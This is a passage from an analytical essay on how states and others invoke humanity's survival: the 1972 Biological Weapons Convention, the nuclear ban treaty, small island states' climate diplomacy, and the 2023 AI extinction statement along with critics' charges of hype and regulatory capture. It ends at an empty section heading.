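The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in March 1971, and that August the superpowers submitted identical drafts. To satisfy the doubters, they included a promise to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. The General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining because it provided for no international control. States began signing on 10 April 1972, and the treaty entered into force on 26 March 1975. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which looks at arms treaties for lessons about AI, describes it as the first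 multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

### Why Washington gave the weapons up

The review that led to Nixon's announcement began in the Pentagon. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of declassified documents, includes an early memorandum in which Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asks for an immediate review of the chemical and biological weapons programmes. National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger then recommended a full study to Nixon. Congress was already asking questions because thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah in 1968 after a nerve gas trial.

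Officials doubted that germs were much use in battle. An infected soldier may fight on for days before he falls ill, sunlight and wind can ruin an attack, and the disease may spread to the attacker's own side. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to retaliate, but Laird did not think it worth having. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled that when he asked Nixon why he did not keep a few such weapons as a deterrent, Nixon answered, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

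Advisers also worried that others might want these weapons. American tests at sea in the 1960s had suggested that one aircraft could infect people over a very large area, at a small fraction of the cost of a nuclear arsenal. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Kissinger, argued that American work on germ weapons would encourage other countries to acquire them. The United States could already destroy any enemy, so a cheap weapon of similar power would mainly help countries that could not. Jonathan Tucker, who reconstructed the decision from declassified papers, gave weight to all these reasons and to Nixon's wish for good publicity during the Vietnam War.

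The classified order that put the decision into effect, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals but exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

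Nixon privately called the Biological Weapons Convention a "jackass treaty" in April 1972, the month it was signed. In August he told the Senate that it would improve the security "of the United States and the world community". Byron (2012), in *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*, quotes the August statement as evidence that Nixon was devoted to peace, though Byron worked for the Nixon Foundation.

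This gives some support to the version of the charge in which "humanity" disguises the speaker's own interest. In private, officials talked mostly about American advantage, and Nixon gave up a weapon he did not want. But the warning about epidemics was reasonable whatever he thought of the treaty, and the army did destroy its stocks, which made people who might have been downwind of those weapons safer. We can't tell from this case whether Nixon would have done the same if it had meant a real loss of American power.

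### What the superpowers left out

Britain's 1969 draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The superpowers dropped this provision. Under the final treaty, a member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore block investigations of themselves, a power that small countries lacked.

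The treaty also lets members keep germs for peaceful and protective purposes and sets no numerical limit. Equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, and a government can destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive and regrow them later from a tiny sample. Inspection was therefore technically difficult, whether or not anyone wanted to avoid it.

The treaty's lack of checks mattered less to states with nuclear weapons, which could threaten to use them in response to a biological attack. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally gave up the chance to reply in kind and received only a promise in return. This fits the hidden-inequality version of the charge, since the same rule for all left some states much better protected than others. But few poor countries had biological weapons to give up, and those with the fewest hospitals had the most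 to fear from an epidemic. Poor countries probably gained from the treaty too, and many had voted for it.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary states, violated it from the start. In the early 1970s its leaders expanded their biological weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists tried to make germs deadlier, harder to diagnose and resistant to treatment. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak.

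The Soviet government had proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after he emigrated that the Soviet military was meanwhile storing smallpox by the ton as a weapon. Historians have not been able to check everything he said, but if he was right, the government was preparing to spread a disease it was helping to eradicate.

Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The lack of inspectors made cheating easier to hide, and also easier to justify, because nobody could easily prove these officials wrong.

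### The protocol that Washington rejected

After the Cold War, members tried to close the gap. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol, an addition to the treaty, that would require governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept routine visits and submit to investigations if another member accused them. A new international organisation would run the system.

In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" and would not improve the ability to catch cheats. The national-security concern was mainly about biodefence, the study of biological weapons to protect against them. Inspectors might learn which diseases American troops had no protection against. The business concern came from drug companies, which feared that inspectors would take details of how they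 made their products.

The two parts of this argument seem to conflict, since the visits were supposedly too weak to expose a weapon but strong enough to expose a secret. Both could be true, because a trained visitor might learn a lot from a vaccine plant without being able to tell whether anyone had made anthrax there at night. But American companies already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whose rules the chemical industry had helped to write. Wolfers had warned that an appeal to national security may serve an industry, and here officials cited the industry's concern alongside the nation's.

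In September *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly copied a Soviet germ bomb and built a small germ factory from parts anyone could buy. Officials said they were only studying what an enemy might do. A Russian or Iranian inspector would probably not have taken their word for it, just as most Americans would not have taken Moscow's word for a similar project. This supports the borrowed-methods version of the charge, that protection brings in national-security secrecy, but the secrecy came from a state defending itself and had little to do with any appeal to humanity.

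Several other governments had also resisted, spending years softening the proposed inspections. Some developing countries also objected to the export controls on biological equipment applied by the Australia Group, a group of mostly rich states, because they thought the controls unfairly kept them from useful technology. After the United States refused, none of these governments had to show how much inspection it would have accepted.

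That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The National Security Archive (2001), a Washington research group then publishing documents on Nixon's decision, wrote that biological warfare had become a real threat "for our government and the public". The FBI later blamed a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A scientific panel concluded that laboratory evidence alone could not settle whether he was responsible. If the FBI was right, the danger to Americans came from a laboratory that their government had wanted to keep closed to inspectors.

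### Still no inspectors

The treaty has 189 members and none has withdrawn, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking it, and Russia accuses the United States of the same through laboratories in Ukraine. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a two-part article from Georgetown University, describes how this quarrel took over the treaty's meetings in 2022, when Russia complained that it had not received "exhaustive answers". Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, the first time any member had used the complaint procedure. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten non-permanent members abstained.

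At the end of 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. At its first session, in March 2023, the group drew up a schedule for 60 days of work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*.

The treaty's members have discussed two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. CBW Events (2025), a project that reports from the meetings, noted that the chair's draft text that summer contained nothing on either. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system.

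The chair of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Working Group submitted a draft final report for the December 2025 session (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025), but the members could not agree on a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). They met again in February 2026, made modest progress and adopted only a procedural report. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) calls this a continuation of a "decades-long misfortune". The group's tenth session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and the group must report to a review conference due in 2027.

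Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the treaty had four permanent employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban employs about 500 people.

### Testing Sears's explanation

According to Sears's theory, summarised in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the 1972 agreement would mean that the humanity framing had prevailed over the national one. His three variables fit the case reasonably well, since the nuclear balance was steadier than in 1946, Laird won out over the Joint Chiefs, and Nixon saw little value in biological weapons.

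But Nixon appealed to humanity's interests in public and to national interests in private, and both arguments led to the same decision, so the American papers don't show that the appeal to humanity prevailed. A simpler explanation is that states agreed only where the interests of the great powers matched everyone else's. Both superpowers could accept a ban on biological weapons, but neither would yet give up chemical weapons, and neither wanted foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

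Explaining the ban by states' interests can become circular if we infer those interests from what states signed. For the United States, we have evidence from before the treaty, in the papers of 1969. We would misjudge the Soviet Union's interests from its signature, because its leaders did not intend to obey the ban. Interests also change. Nixon kept chemical weapons as a deterrent, but his successors accepted a ban on them with inspections, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023.

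Belfield, in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the convention should count as a success, given that the Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest ever and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. The answer depends partly on Sears's own standard, quoted in *Against Aschenbrenner*, that an appeal to humanity fails if states do not respond enough "to reduce or neutralize the danger". The treaty did not neutralise the danger, but it may have reduced it, because the American programme ended and governments now accuse one another of having biological weapons instead of claiming a right to them. However, the Soviet programme grew while the treaty was in force, and Iraq and South Africa ran secret programmes.

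Nobody has found evidence that any state tried to build a biological weapon able to threaten humanity's survival. In its first decades, the convention therefore mostly protected soldiers, cities and perhaps whole countries. Engineered pandemics might threaten humanity as a whole. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) calls the pace of biological science a "defining test" for the convention. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants new measures to cover risks from AI and attacks on agriculture and equipment as well.

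These dangers could bring the interests of strong states closer to everyone else's. A contagious engineered virus would probably reach the attacker's own country, and Nixon's threat of nuclear revenge is no use against an outbreak that nobody can trace. The strongest states therefore have better reasons to want checks than they had in 1972. But they also have larger drug industries and more biodefence research that they would rather not show to inspectors.

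## Appeals to humanity by weaker states: the nuclear ban treaty and climate change

The disguise version of the charge, that "humanity" is a cover for the speaker's own interest, is usually made against powerful speakers. It fits the atomic talks of 1946 and the ban on biological weapons fairly well, because the strongest states wrote the proposals. But in the past two decades, the governments that invoked humanity most insistently about nuclear weapons had none themselves. On climate change, some of the most persistent were countries with populations small enough to fit in a football stadium.

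### From burns and harvests to a treaty

Norway invited governments to a conference in Oslo in March 2013 to discuss what a nuclear explosion does to people, but the five permanent members of the Security Council did not attend. Disarmament talks had usually dealt with warheads and missiles, and the nuclear powers have most of the experts on those. The Oslo meeting dealt with burns, hospitals and food supplies, which a doctor from any country could discuss. Norway concluded in its summary that probably no state or international body could cope with the emergency after even one explosion.

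Mexico held a second conference in February 2014 and Austria a third that December, which the United States and Britain did attend. At the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons for everyone, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) barred only most states from having nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate about theirs. More than 120 governments endorsed the Austrian text, which became known as the Humanitarian Pledge.

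On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend. Its parliament had insisted on attending, and its government then judged the text incompatible with NATO membership. The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. It bans every stage from development to the threat of use, and also requires parties to help victims and clean up contaminated land, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The treaty's preamble states that the risks of nuclear weapons "concern the security of all humanity".

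### The answer from the nuclear powers

The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they would never join the treaty. They credited nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace "in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years". They made no such claim for Africa or the Pacific, where they had tested nuclear weapons.

Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, had made the better argument in March, when she stood outside the hall with allied diplomats and asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban. A government that obeyed the treaty would be vulnerable to one that cheated, and the treaty leaves much of the verification of disarmament to an authority that its members have not yet chosen. A ban might also put more pressure on democracies, where campaigners can demonstrate, than on Russia or North Korea.

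In October 2020, as the treaty neared the fifty ratifications it needed, the United States wrote to governments that had joined, told them they had made a "strategic error" and urged them to withdraw. It did so even though it said the treaty could not affect its policy.

The treaty's members gave their fullest reply in a March 2025 declaration, which MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) describes. They argued that deterrence depends on the risk of nuclear war, which threatens everyone's survival. They therefore accept that deterrence might protect somebody for a time but deny that it can do so without endangering everyone else. Haley's question remains open, because showing that deterrence is dangerous does not explain how to give it up safely when one rival refuses.

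### What the sponsors gained and gave up

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the proposal to start negotiations on the ban. South Africa had once built bombs, but by then all six had promised under the NPT not to have any. Under the ban they would give up only weapons they had already renounced, while nine other states would have to give up weapons they considered essential. The Soviet proposal of 1946 was similarly one-sided, since it would have disarmed only the Americans. The sponsors also gained a forum in which they, rather than the great powers, set the terms.

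States that join the treaty give up the nuclear protection that about thirty other non-nuclear states rely on, because members may not host anybody's nuclear weapons or ask an ally to threaten their use. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but decided not to sign after American warnings about military cooperation, and later joined NATO. Kazakhstan joined the treaty although it belongs to a military alliance with Russia. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025) reports that the country's deputy foreign minister attributed its position to the more than 450 nuclear tests it had endured.

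Kazakhstan therefore has an interest in the ban, but it is open about it. The treaty's sponsors also did not exempt themselves, as a government that invoked humanity to disguise its own interests might do. Nearly everybody shares their interest in not dying in another country's nuclear war. A state giving up a weapon it still valued would be stronger evidence of sincerity, but no state has done so under the ban treaty.

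The treaty also deals awkwardly with the test victims it was meant to draw attention to. It makes each member responsible for helping victims on its own territory, with support from the others. States that carried out tests are also responsible, but only if they join. Kazakhstan and the Pacific state of Kiribati therefore have legal duties arising from Soviet, British and American explosions, while Russia, Britain and the United States have none under the treaty. The Marshall Islands, which include the Bikini test site, voted for the text in 2017 but had still not signed it in 2024. They depend on the United States for their defence and much of their budget.

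### From humanity's existence to that of states

The treaty's members changed how they described the danger. In late 2023 they called nuclear weapons an "existential threat to humanity as a whole". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, repeated those words at their next meeting, in 2025, according to The Astana Times. In their declaration from that meeting, the members emphasised a threat to the security and ultimately the existence of all states, whether they own nuclear weapons, rely on an ally's for protection or reject them. Austria had prepared a report for the meeting on the members' own security concerns.

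This was a sensible way to talk to governments, and Lewis-Jones also recommends appealing to their national security. But it lends considerable support to the dependence version of the charge, which holds that even a sincere plan for humanity ends up as a plan for state security. A campaign that had first focused on burned bodies now made its case in the language of defence ministries because it had to persuade them.

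*postnuclear worldmaking and counterhegemony against catastrophic failures of imagination* counts the treaty as a challenge to the nuclear powers but criticises the humanitarian coalition's picture of the future as unnecessarily conservative. The coalition offers "our present world, without nuclear weapons", and so asks for no other great political change. It could answer that 122 governments voted for this cautious version of the treaty, and that few would have voted to give up much of their sovereignty.

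### Two conferences in 2026

The NPT's members met in New York in the spring of 2026 to review the treaty. On 22 May, after four weeks, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up on an agreed text. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had tried to reach agreement by removing a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals, a statement that Iran was not complying with its obligations, and any expression of concern about North Korea's programme. The members still did not agree, and the reason was not yet clear the next day.

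This was the third Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in a row to fail. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear facilities it controlled, according to UN News' *UN chief disappointed nuclear treaty conference ends without consensus* (2022). Both times a regional quarrel was enough to stop 191 members from agreeing, and nobody had to argue that humanity should run the risk of nuclear war. This fits Buzan and Wæver's view that conflicts between particular states usually take priority over larger dangers.

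The ban treaty's first review conference, from 30 November to 4 December, went better. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the 75 members agreed on a declaration and on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and charities willing to help. They put off creating a trust fund to pay for the work. Another 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty attended, and 46 more observed, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

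States agree more easily on a ban when those that would have to disarm are absent. More than 12,000 warheads remain. *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, still saw some effect on the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans, and France had widened its compensation law. The timing alone does not show that the conference caused either step, since veterans and islanders had campaigned for decades. If she is right, the ban has so far done more to help people already harmed by the bombs than to help humanity avoid a war.

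### China's silence about extinction

Vuori finds in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* that China does not argue from humanity's survival, even though it seems the nuclear power most likely to join an appeal of this kind, having called for abolition since its first test in 1964. He bases this finding on leaders' speeches, military doctrine, arms-control diplomacy and popular protest spanning seventy years.

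Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow in 1957 that if half of humankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought this naive and dangerous. In China in the 1960s, warning that a nuclear war would destroy the world counted as politically reactionary. China objected to the bomb as a means of domination, first by the Americans and later by the Soviets as well.

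Vuori explains this attitude by noting that China long had no reliable way to strike back, so dwelling on the bomb's power would have frightened its own people without protecting them. China later built up its arsenal and came to share some of the other nuclear powers' concerns. It abstained with India and Pakistan when the UN voted to begin negotiations on a ban, and it stayed away from the talks. It has since joined the other four permanent members of the Security Council in rejecting the treaty. It maintains that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first, which allows it to favour abolition while doing little to bring it about.

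The disguise version is about the interests behind what governments say about humanity, but Mao's government had an interest in not mentioning humanity's survival at all. A study limited to speeches about human extinction would have left out Mao, even though he was one of the few people who could have started a nuclear war.

### The death of a nation

In October 1987 President Maumoon Abdul Gayoom of the Maldives told the UN General Assembly that a two-metre rise in sea level would virtually submerge his country. He called this "the death of a nation". He added that the Maldives had not contributed to the danger and could not save itself alone.

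Gayoom was speaking mainly about the Maldives. Most people could survive its loss, so this was an existential threat to a state, not an existential risk to humanity. Small islands connected the two by presenting themselves as the first victims of a danger that would later reach others. But they never needed to pretend that their interests were the same as humanity's, because the threat to them was alarming enough.

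Small island and low-lying states formed an alliance in 1990 and the next year proposed an insurance pool to compensate countries that lost land to the sea. Industrial countries would pay into it according to their wealth and emissions. The UN climate convention of 1992 mentioned insurance but created no pool. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, the islands won a reference to limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Roughly in return, the accompanying decision stated that the article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation.

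*The Implications of Securitizing the Environment in Apocalyptic Times* (Stathopulos, 2019) suggests that people without official power can gain influence by describing climate change as an apocalypse, citing the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg as an example. The island states' record partly supports this. They gained a hearing and a temperature goal by talking about survival, but the people they addressed kept control of the money.

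### The Security Council takes up the weather

Britain brought climate change before the Security Council for the first time on 17 April 2007. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said the dangers they faced were no less serious than those to nations threatened by guns and bombs. Tuvalu's ambassador spoke of a "warming war" whose weapons were chimneys and exhaust pipes.

Many other developing countries objected to holding the debate in the Security Council. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, complained that the Council was encroaching on the work of other UN bodies. Every state has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Council has only fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Climate negotiations also start from the principle that rich countries owe more because they have emitted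 more. A debate about a shared threat to peace might leave that principle out, which would benefit countries such as Britain, which had burned coal on a large scale for longer than any other country.

Here governments themselves were making the hidden-inequality version of the charge, that speaking of one humanity conceals who causes a danger and who suffers from it. The objection was fair, but the phrase "developing countries" also concealed differences among those countries. China, which was about to become or had just become the world's largest emitter, was on the same side as countries that would lose their land. Vuori quotes a Chinese planning document from that year that called climate change "ultimately an issue of development". China said that the Council lacked the professional competence to deal with the subject and suggested that there be no follow-up.

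In 2009 the Pacific islands persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask for a report on climate and security, and in 2011 the Security Council agreed on a cautious statement. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. It imposed no sanctions and authorized no intervention, and 113 countries sponsored it.

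On 13 December twelve of the fifteen Council members voted in favour. Russia vetoed the draft, India also voted against it, and China abstained. Russia argued that the text would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and could give the Council a pretext for interfering in almost any country. India said the climate convention was the proper place for decisions and accused rich countries of failing to deliver the money they had promised. China also wanted the subject kept mainly within the climate talks, and doubted that the draft would help the countries concerned.

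Russia earns part of its income from oil and gas, so objecting on procedural grounds suited its interests. India burns a lot of coal, but it emits far less per person than the United States or Europe, and it was right about climate finance. The draft was too mild to justify fears of intervention, though a country that had seen the Security Council's powers grow during the "war on terror" might worry about later resolutions. Niger, one of the poorest countries in the world, had sponsored the draft because it thought drought was making its own war worse.

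### Borders, bases and instability

The day before the 2007 debate, a group of retired American generals and admirals published a report that called climate change a "threat multiplier", something that makes existing conflicts worse. The phrase spread quickly through Western defence ministries and the UN. Because it leaves open who is threatened, islanders talking about their homes and generals talking about their next deployment could both use it.

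In a scenario the Pentagon commissioned in 2003, the climate changed abruptly and the United States strengthened its borders against starving migrants from the Caribbean and Latin America. In 2019 it reviewed 79 of its most important bases and found that 53 already faced recurrent flooding. European officials wrote about migration, unstable neighbours and competition for the Arctic.

All of these may be real problems, and it is the job of defence ministries to plan for them. But their remedies protect different people. A sea wall around a naval base in Virginia protects the base but not Tuvalu, and in the 2003 scenario, an islander who had lost everything and came to the border counted as part of the threat.

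Snow (2024), in *Responding to the West's environmental security paradox*, criticises Western security institutions for focusing on how environmental decline will affect rivals and poor countries, and on the migration or extremism that may follow. They largely avoid the fact that ordinary Western behaviour is a main cause of the decline. That behaviour includes military activity. At the 1997 Kyoto climate talks, American negotiators obtained an exemption for fuel used in multinational military operations, and governments still decide how fully to report their forces' emissions.

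Snow wants governments to ask of every policy whether it involves severe damage to the natural world, because their own survival depends on that world. She does not propose replacing national security with the security of humanity, so officials who would ignore an appeal on behalf of the species might listen to her. Her approach could also be fragile, since a minister can quickly redefine national security. In March 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap", although its coastal bases were still as exposed to the sea as before.

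Vuori notes that China's army has had a committee of climate experts since 2008 but has explicitly declined to link the climate with national security, apart from the army's role in disaster relief. The government preferred to treat emissions as a matter for planners and diplomats, which left it freer to decide how fast to cut them. It accepted an international commitment in 2015, once it could present the commitment as its own choice. Dependence on foreign oil gave it another reason to build wind and solar plants, and it continued to expand the use of coal.

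China briefly changed its language in 2019, when its representative told the UN Security Council that climate change was undermining peace and stability in some regions. In 2020 he called it a development issue with "no direct linkage" to security. Under this position, the Council could still consider climate change in particular countries, but could not take up anything that would give it authority over China's power stations.

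### The opinion of July 2025

Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, sought an opinion from the International Court of Justice on what states owe each other over climate change. Law students in the region had started campaigning for one in 2019. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, agreed to request it.

At the International Court of Justice's hearings on climate change, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia all argued that states' duties were essentially those in the climate treaties, which leave each government to set its own target. On 23 July 2025 the judges unanimously disagreed, finding that general international law also obliges states to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not they belong to the treaties. A state may breach this duty by failing to control companies, including those that extract fossil fuels. It may then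 have to end the breach and, if an injured state can prove a sufficient link between the breach and the damage, pay reparation.

The Court called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions". It also set out who owes what to whom, so a claim about everyone's survival need not obscure who caused the danger. But its advisory opinion is not binding, and no one can make a large emitter appear in court without its consent. Each injured state would still have to show how much of its loss came from a particular country's emissions, which is difficult because the gases mix in the air.

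### States that expect to last

Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that such appeals have failed partly because officials tend to treat nuclear weapons and climate change as lasting conditions. They call this "eternalizing" the danger, and trace it to an assumption built into the system of sovereign states that time goes on indefinitely. They study the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992.

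Eternalising the bomb, or treating it as permanent, matters most when small risks accumulate. In *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) contrast two assumptions about the yearly risk of nuclear war. If the risk stays constant, war becomes almost certain over time. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, as in a calculation by the political scientist Joseph Nye, the total risk for all time is only about 5 per cent. (Uchaev and Kvartalnov describe the yearly fall as 80 per cent, but that would make the total about 1.25 per cent.) An official who eternalises the bomb is in effect counting on something like Nye's calculation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find both assumptions implausible because the danger has risen and fallen with each crisis.

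They also observe that the ban treaty tries to outlaw nuclear weapons within the existing system of states, whereas their argument implies that taking extinction seriously would push governments to accept some authority above them. The treaty looks weak here, since a sovereign state can decline to join.

Their explanation is hard to distinguish from a simpler one, that officials think only about the next election. Such officials would neglect a distant catastrophe just as thoroughly as officials who assume the world will go on for ever. Better evidence would come from what officials wrote when they did consider the long run.

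The small island states also behaved differently than the theory would suggest. Tuvalu's leaders have thought harder than most about the end of their country, and in 2023 they responded by amending its constitution to say that the state will remain in perpetuity even if it loses its land. The International Court of Justice gave this some support in 2025, when it said that a state does not necessarily cease to exist if it loses one of the elements of statehood. Tuvaluans had good reason to want a state that outlasts its territory, because it could preserve citizenship and fishing rights for people who may have to live abroad.

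### Who had to be persuaded

These cases count against the disguise version as a general account of appeals to humanity. Weak states made many of these appeals, spoke openly about their own losses and asked for rules they would have to follow themselves. This doesn't make them selfless, or settle whether a great power that uses the same words means them. There is also little evidence here for the borrowed-methods version, in which protecting humanity brings in secrecy and emergency powers. Governments negotiated the ban in a conference hall with campaigners present, and the island states took their case to a public court. Russia did warn about intervention, but as something the Council might do later.

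Appeals to common survival do not have to hide inequality. Island states and victims of nuclear tests used them to show who was suffering and who was responsible. The inequality dropped out when others took over the subject, as when defence planners wrote about migrants and left out the emissions. Elsewhere the inequality was visible but persisted. Everybody at the ban treaty's conference knew who had exploded the bombs, but the members still could not agree on a fund to pay for the damage.

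The dependence version is the strongest, because each appeal ended with a request to the states that had the weapons, the emissions or the money. Tuvalu's agreement with Australia, one of the world's largest coal exporters, shows what a weaker state can have to give up in return for help. Under the agreement, which took effect in August 2024, Australia promised to help after disasters and to allow up to 280 Tuvaluans a year, out of a population of about 10,000, to settle in Australia. It also recognised that Tuvalu would remain a state regardless of sea-level rise. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with any other country, a clause that mainly concerns China.

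## Warnings of extinction from AI and the interests of those who give them

Some of the most prominent warnings of extinction from artificial intelligence come from the people who build and sell it. Tuvalu, by contrast, warned about the rising sea when other countries had produced nearly all the emissions.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and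 Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but Meta's leaders did not.

The sentence does not specify who might die out, though readers took it to mean humans, or who creates the risk and what anyone should do about it. This vagueness made it easy to sign. An epidemiologist and a chief executive with a larger model in training could both agree with it, because signing committed neither of them to stop anything. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb. Bohr and Franck had those conversations, but the American government still built and used the bomb.

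### Three accusations

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked on the same day whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product could end the world would suggest that it is extremely powerful, which could attract investors and customers. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, both critics of the industry, wrote that summer about "end-of-humanity hype".

Critics make a second accusation, that the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Large firms can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small competitor. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws he thought were damaging start-ups. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said much the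 same about Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in 2023.

The third accusation is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs. Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers argued this in the spring of 2023, as did an editorial in the journal *Nature* that June. An essay in Flux, an online magazine, asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggests that AI's builders find it easier to warn of a hypothetical threat than to deal with the damage AI is already doing.

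These critics disagree with one another. The ethics researchers think the warnings help companies avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks they lead to too much of it. The critics also have interests of their own. Sacks was a venture capitalist with investments in AI, and LeCun's employer gave its models away, so strict rules on releasing models would have hurt the company. As with the roofer, these interests are only a reason to check what the critics say.

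### Whether fear sells the product

Warnings of extinction from AI predate the products, so the belief behind them did not begin as advertising. Bostrom was writing about machine superintelligence around the turn of the century, and Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI and five years before the company had much to sell. The belief may still have become a commercial asset, since OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited staff and raised money by presenting themselves as companies that would build a dangerous technology carefully.

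Amodei's January 2026 essay shows how the same words can serve as both a warning and a sales pitch. He describes future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that appears twelve times by Quartz's count. That prospect might frighten a defence minister and attract a drug company as a customer. Quartz read the essay as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement".

Talk of extinction does not seem to work very well as advertising to the general public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about their own death and find exponential growth hard to picture. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. But the audience that matters to an AI company may be a few hundred investors, whom these tests did not reach.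 Meta has raised and spent enormous sums on AI although its leaders did not sign the statement, which suggests that a firm can attract capital without warning of extinction.

A reputation for danger can also hurt a company's business. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The department cited national security without explaining further, so nobody can say that the company's own warnings caused the order, though they can hardly have made it less likely.

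### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

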